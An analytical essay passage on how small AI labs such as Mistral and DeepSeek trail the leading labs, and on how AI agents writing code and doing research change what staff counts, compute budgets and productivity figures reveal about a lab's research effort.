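There is decent evidence that competition forced Mistral to grow. Developpez.com's *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* argues that the company lost ground to American and Chinese rivals because it lacked compute and money, and then began selling European customers independence from foreign suppliers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, attributes the abilities of its latest model, Large 4, to much more computing power, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper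 les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). Mistral also borrowed $830 million for chips, which suggests that its original approach was not enough to keep up.

But part of Mistral's growth is outside model development. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use some of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), so Mistral is building capacity for more than its own training runs. Mistral also says that it operates in 20 countries and serves more than 125 large companies, which takes salespeople and engineers who have little to do with building models.

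Competition therefore seems to have forced Mistral to get more compute, but it is much less clear whether the company also needed more researchers. Moonshot released its most successful model with about 300 people and then kept the team at that size, which suggests that a lab can keep up for a while without adding staff.

Mistral has grown but is still small compared with the leading labs. The €3 billion it raised in September, a record for a European technology company, would pay for about one month of Anthropic's compute.

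### How far the small labs trail

The best measurement of the gap compares countries rather than individual companies. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of ability. In January 2026 it calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison is only a rough guide to small labs, because it also includes models from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies.

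DeepSeek's history fits that range. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claimed performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o, first released seven months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated two months earlier. V3 scored higher on some mathematics and programming tests, but lower than both models on factual questions in English and slightly lower than Claude on software engineering. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model of the same kind.

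The evidence on Mistral comes from the company itself. It introduced Large 4 on October 6, 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time. According to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026), early results put it in competition with open Chinese models on several tasks but below the best American systems. Two days after the launch, Mensch said on French radio that Mistral was only a few months from catching up, and promised much better performance in mathematics soon. It is hard to give that forecast much weight, because the American labs will also improve in those months and Mensch has a product to sell.

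Release dates can also make small labs look closer to the leading labs than they are, because the leading labs often use a model internally for some time before releasing it. Test scores cover only part of what users want. A model can match a rival's score on programming puzzles and still make more mistakes on a week-long project.

### Leading and following

A small staff was once enough to lead the field, since OpenAI had only 375 employees shortly before it released GPT-4. By 2026 each of the leading labs had thousands of employees and far more compute, and labs with a few hundred people trailed them.

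Following is easier than leading. A follower knows that a result is possible and often has a good idea of how the leader got it, much as the Soviet Union knew in 1945 that a bomb would work. It can skip many of the experiments that failed elsewhere, which account for much of a leader's compute. It can also wait for costs to fall. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, a lab that arrives seven months late needs only a little more than half as much. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accused Chinese labs of training on their models' outputs, which would let those labs benefit somewhat from the leaders' spending.

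DeepSeek shows that small teams can produce original research. Its V3 report describes a new way to divide work among the parts of a model and the first successful use of 8-bit training at such a scale, and DeepSeek published both for anyone to use. But small teams have not recently shown that they can turn such research into the strongest model before a larger lab does.

That could be due to a lack of compute rather than people. DeepSeek had perhaps a few percent of OpenAI's compute, so its record does not show what 200 such researchers could do with OpenAI's chips. Moonshot's decision not to grow suggests that its executives don't think it is short of staff. The leading labs may also have large technical teams partly because they have so much compute to use.

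Every lab in this group also depends on inputs it bought or borrowed. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips and relied on a hedge fund's money. Mistral is trying to free Europe from foreign suppliers, but La Clé Publique points out that its essential chips still come from an American company. DeepSeek has turned to Huawei, but that still leaves it dependent on a supplier. Most of Huawei's roughly 200,000 employees work on phones, networks and other products, but DeepSeek could not make the chips without a company of that kind.

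DeepSeek and Mistral therefore support a limited version of the claim that a small lab is enough. A few hundred very capable people can build a model that trails the best by several months, as long as they have funding and a supplier willing to sell them chips. The compute for DeepSeek's V3 probably cost tens of millions of dollars, but the hardware available to the lab was worth hundreds of millions or more, and both labs now expect to spend billions.

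A lag of months is a serious commercial problem for Mistral, because a company that sells a weaker model at the same price will lose customers. The lag matters less to a government that worries about what a model could help someone do, because a small lab's model will reach the same abilities within a year. Similarly, the Soviet Union became a nuclear power even though it tested its first bomb four years after the United States.

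## Whether AI agents make staff counts less informative

A lab with 300 employees in 2026 can do more than one with 300 employees could in 2023, because AI agents now write much of the code and carry out some of the research. How much less informative this makes staff counts depends on how useful an hour of agent work is. At Anthropic, agents already work six hours for every hour employees work.

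### What the companies' figures count

The most quoted figures are for code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, which engineers then approved (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives earlier figures of 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by the fall of 2025. By October 2026 Pichai thought the percentage was no longer useful, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai says measuring code written by AI no longer makes sense at Google*, title translated).

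Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes more than 80 percent of the lines of code entering the company's production codebase to its model Claude as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company's leaders have also cited a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at 80 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* points out that this could mean only that AI plays some part in most coding tasks.

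A line of code counts as AI-written even if an engineer decided what it should do and spent an hour checking it. An 80 percent share of AI-written code therefore doesn't mean a lab could do the same work with a fifth of its engineers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for research. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent succeeds. OpenAI considers its agents equivalent to a research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

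Anthropic has published an experiment that comes closer to measuring research itself. The research question was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a compute cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

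Judgment is harder to automate. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step in 129 cases where a researcher had gone off course. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

### How far compute can replace researchers

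Economists study this kind of question with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amounts of inputs. Here the inputs are labor and the compute used for experiments, and the output is research progress. Agents that do a researcher's thinking count as labor, even though they run on chips like the experiments do.

The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard formula is:

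output = (½ × compute^p + ½ × labor^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose a lab starts with one unit of each input, and agents then multiply its labor by nine while its compute for experiments stays the same. If σ is 2, then p is ½, and output rises to (½ × 1 + ½ × 3)² = 4. The table gives the results for other values.

| σ | Output with nine times the labor | Highest possible output, however much labor |
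|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | No limit |
| 1 | 3 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is low, a lab with unlimited agents would soon run out of useful things for them to do, and its results would depend on its chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each lab's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and got 2.58, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes. A second version, which replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that adding staff without running more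 experiments achieves nothing.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and labs shifted their spending toward it, as they would if compute could replace researchers. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if nothing else could replace those experiments.

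Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct data on most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is in the range that indicates complements. The data also end before agents did much of the work.

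Later research hasn't settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model. An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce there. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing capacity for experiments on its Astra models by 59 percent in a week, but greater use of other models offset about 85 percent of the drop, evidently because researchers had other experiments waiting.

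### Output per person

The most extreme case of one person doing a team's work is the conversion of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time as they converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which is about 100 times as much human labor.

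The task suited agents unusually well because the old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and an existing test suite with more than a million checks could catch mistakes. The conversion still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. He writes that the team would never have attempted the rewrite without AI, so the agents didn't save three years of labor.

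Gains in ordinary work are much smaller. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered in June 2025 a doubling of output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was proposing 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2. AI may not have caused all of that increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was a 46 percent increase. The gain was 44 percent in newer code and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older code.

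More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Using all the available kinds of AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent and the number of projects people worked on by 50 percent, but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. More new apps appeared in online stores, but total use of new apps did not increase.

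Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. With equal weights in the formula above, that elasticity would cap the gain at 26 percent, no matter how much code the agents wrote.

Evidence from the labs lies between these extremes. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, 130 members of its research teams estimated how much more they produced with AI than they would have without it. The median answer was about four times as much, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long 41 OpenAI engineers' work would have taken without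 AI. By these estimates, the engineers did more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work on 8 percent of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

### Why the labs keep hiring

If agents simply replaced employees, the labs would need fewer of them. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept growing fast.

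Sales and support account for part of this. Anthropic's staff outside its technical teams grew from roughly 370 at the end of 2024 to 2,300 in September 2026, which is 44 percent of the total increase. The rest of the increase was about 2,400 technical staff. The division between technical and other staff is also becoming less clear. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what business staff did with the company's coding agent.

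A second explanation is that people have to check the agents' work. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its employees now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. In a study by He and colleagues, the number of code changes at one company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled.

That company mostly responded by automating review instead of hiring reviewers. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 percent. Reversals of faulty changes did not become more common, though this is a crude measure of quality. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in the public code of AI developers. Among developers it classes as fleet operators, the share of changes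 that a human reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The need for review therefore explains some of the demand for experienced engineers, but it may soon stop doing so.

Competition for talent gives labs a reason to hire researchers before they need them, because a researcher who joins one lab is no longer available to its rivals. Fortune (2026), citing the data company Zeki, reports that Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, and a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

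Agents may also make each employee more valuable. An engineer who can direct several agents is worth more to a lab, and a company with spare money and ideas will want more such engineers. This seems to be the best explanation for the technical hiring, since it also explains the extremely high pay.

### If labor moves from payroll to compute

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Each researcher in the top tenth used at least $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. Anthropic's personnel cost about $1.2 million per person a year, so the heaviest users' agents may cost as much as the users themselves, although a lab pays less for agent time than its customers do.

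Adding agents to a headcount by their running time would be misleading, because nobody knows how many of those hours replaced human work. At six agent-hours per employee-hour, Anthropic's 5,300 people would become about 37,000. Output is a better guide. If AI makes Anthropic's 3,000 technical staff four times as productive, as the staff poll suggests, they do the work of 12,000 unaided people. If the gain is only the 30 percent that Demirer and colleagues found for releases, they do the work of 3,900. The higher figure is three times the size of Los Alamos's staff at the end of the war, and the lower figure is about the same size. Both are a tenth or less of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

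Budgets remain more informative than headcounts as AI agents take over work. When an agent takes over a task, the cost of the task moves from personnel to compute but stays in the lab's total spending, so total spending can still be compared. But comparing Anthropic's payroll with the budget of Los Alamos leaves out a growing part of Anthropic's research effort. Outsiders may also mistake that effort for customer service, because an agent doing research and a chatbot answering a customer both use inference compute.

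Counting agents as workers would also overlap with the wider counts, which already include the people who make and operate the chips that agents run on. Similarly, counts of the Oak Ridge workforce don't include the pumps at K-25.

For a state or private group trying to catch up, agents would make a shortage of programmers less serious but a shortage of chips more serious, because both the agents and their experiments need chips. Agents would help less with a shortage of people who have led a large training run. Humans still make most of the decisions about what to run, and at OpenAI high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the agents' output.
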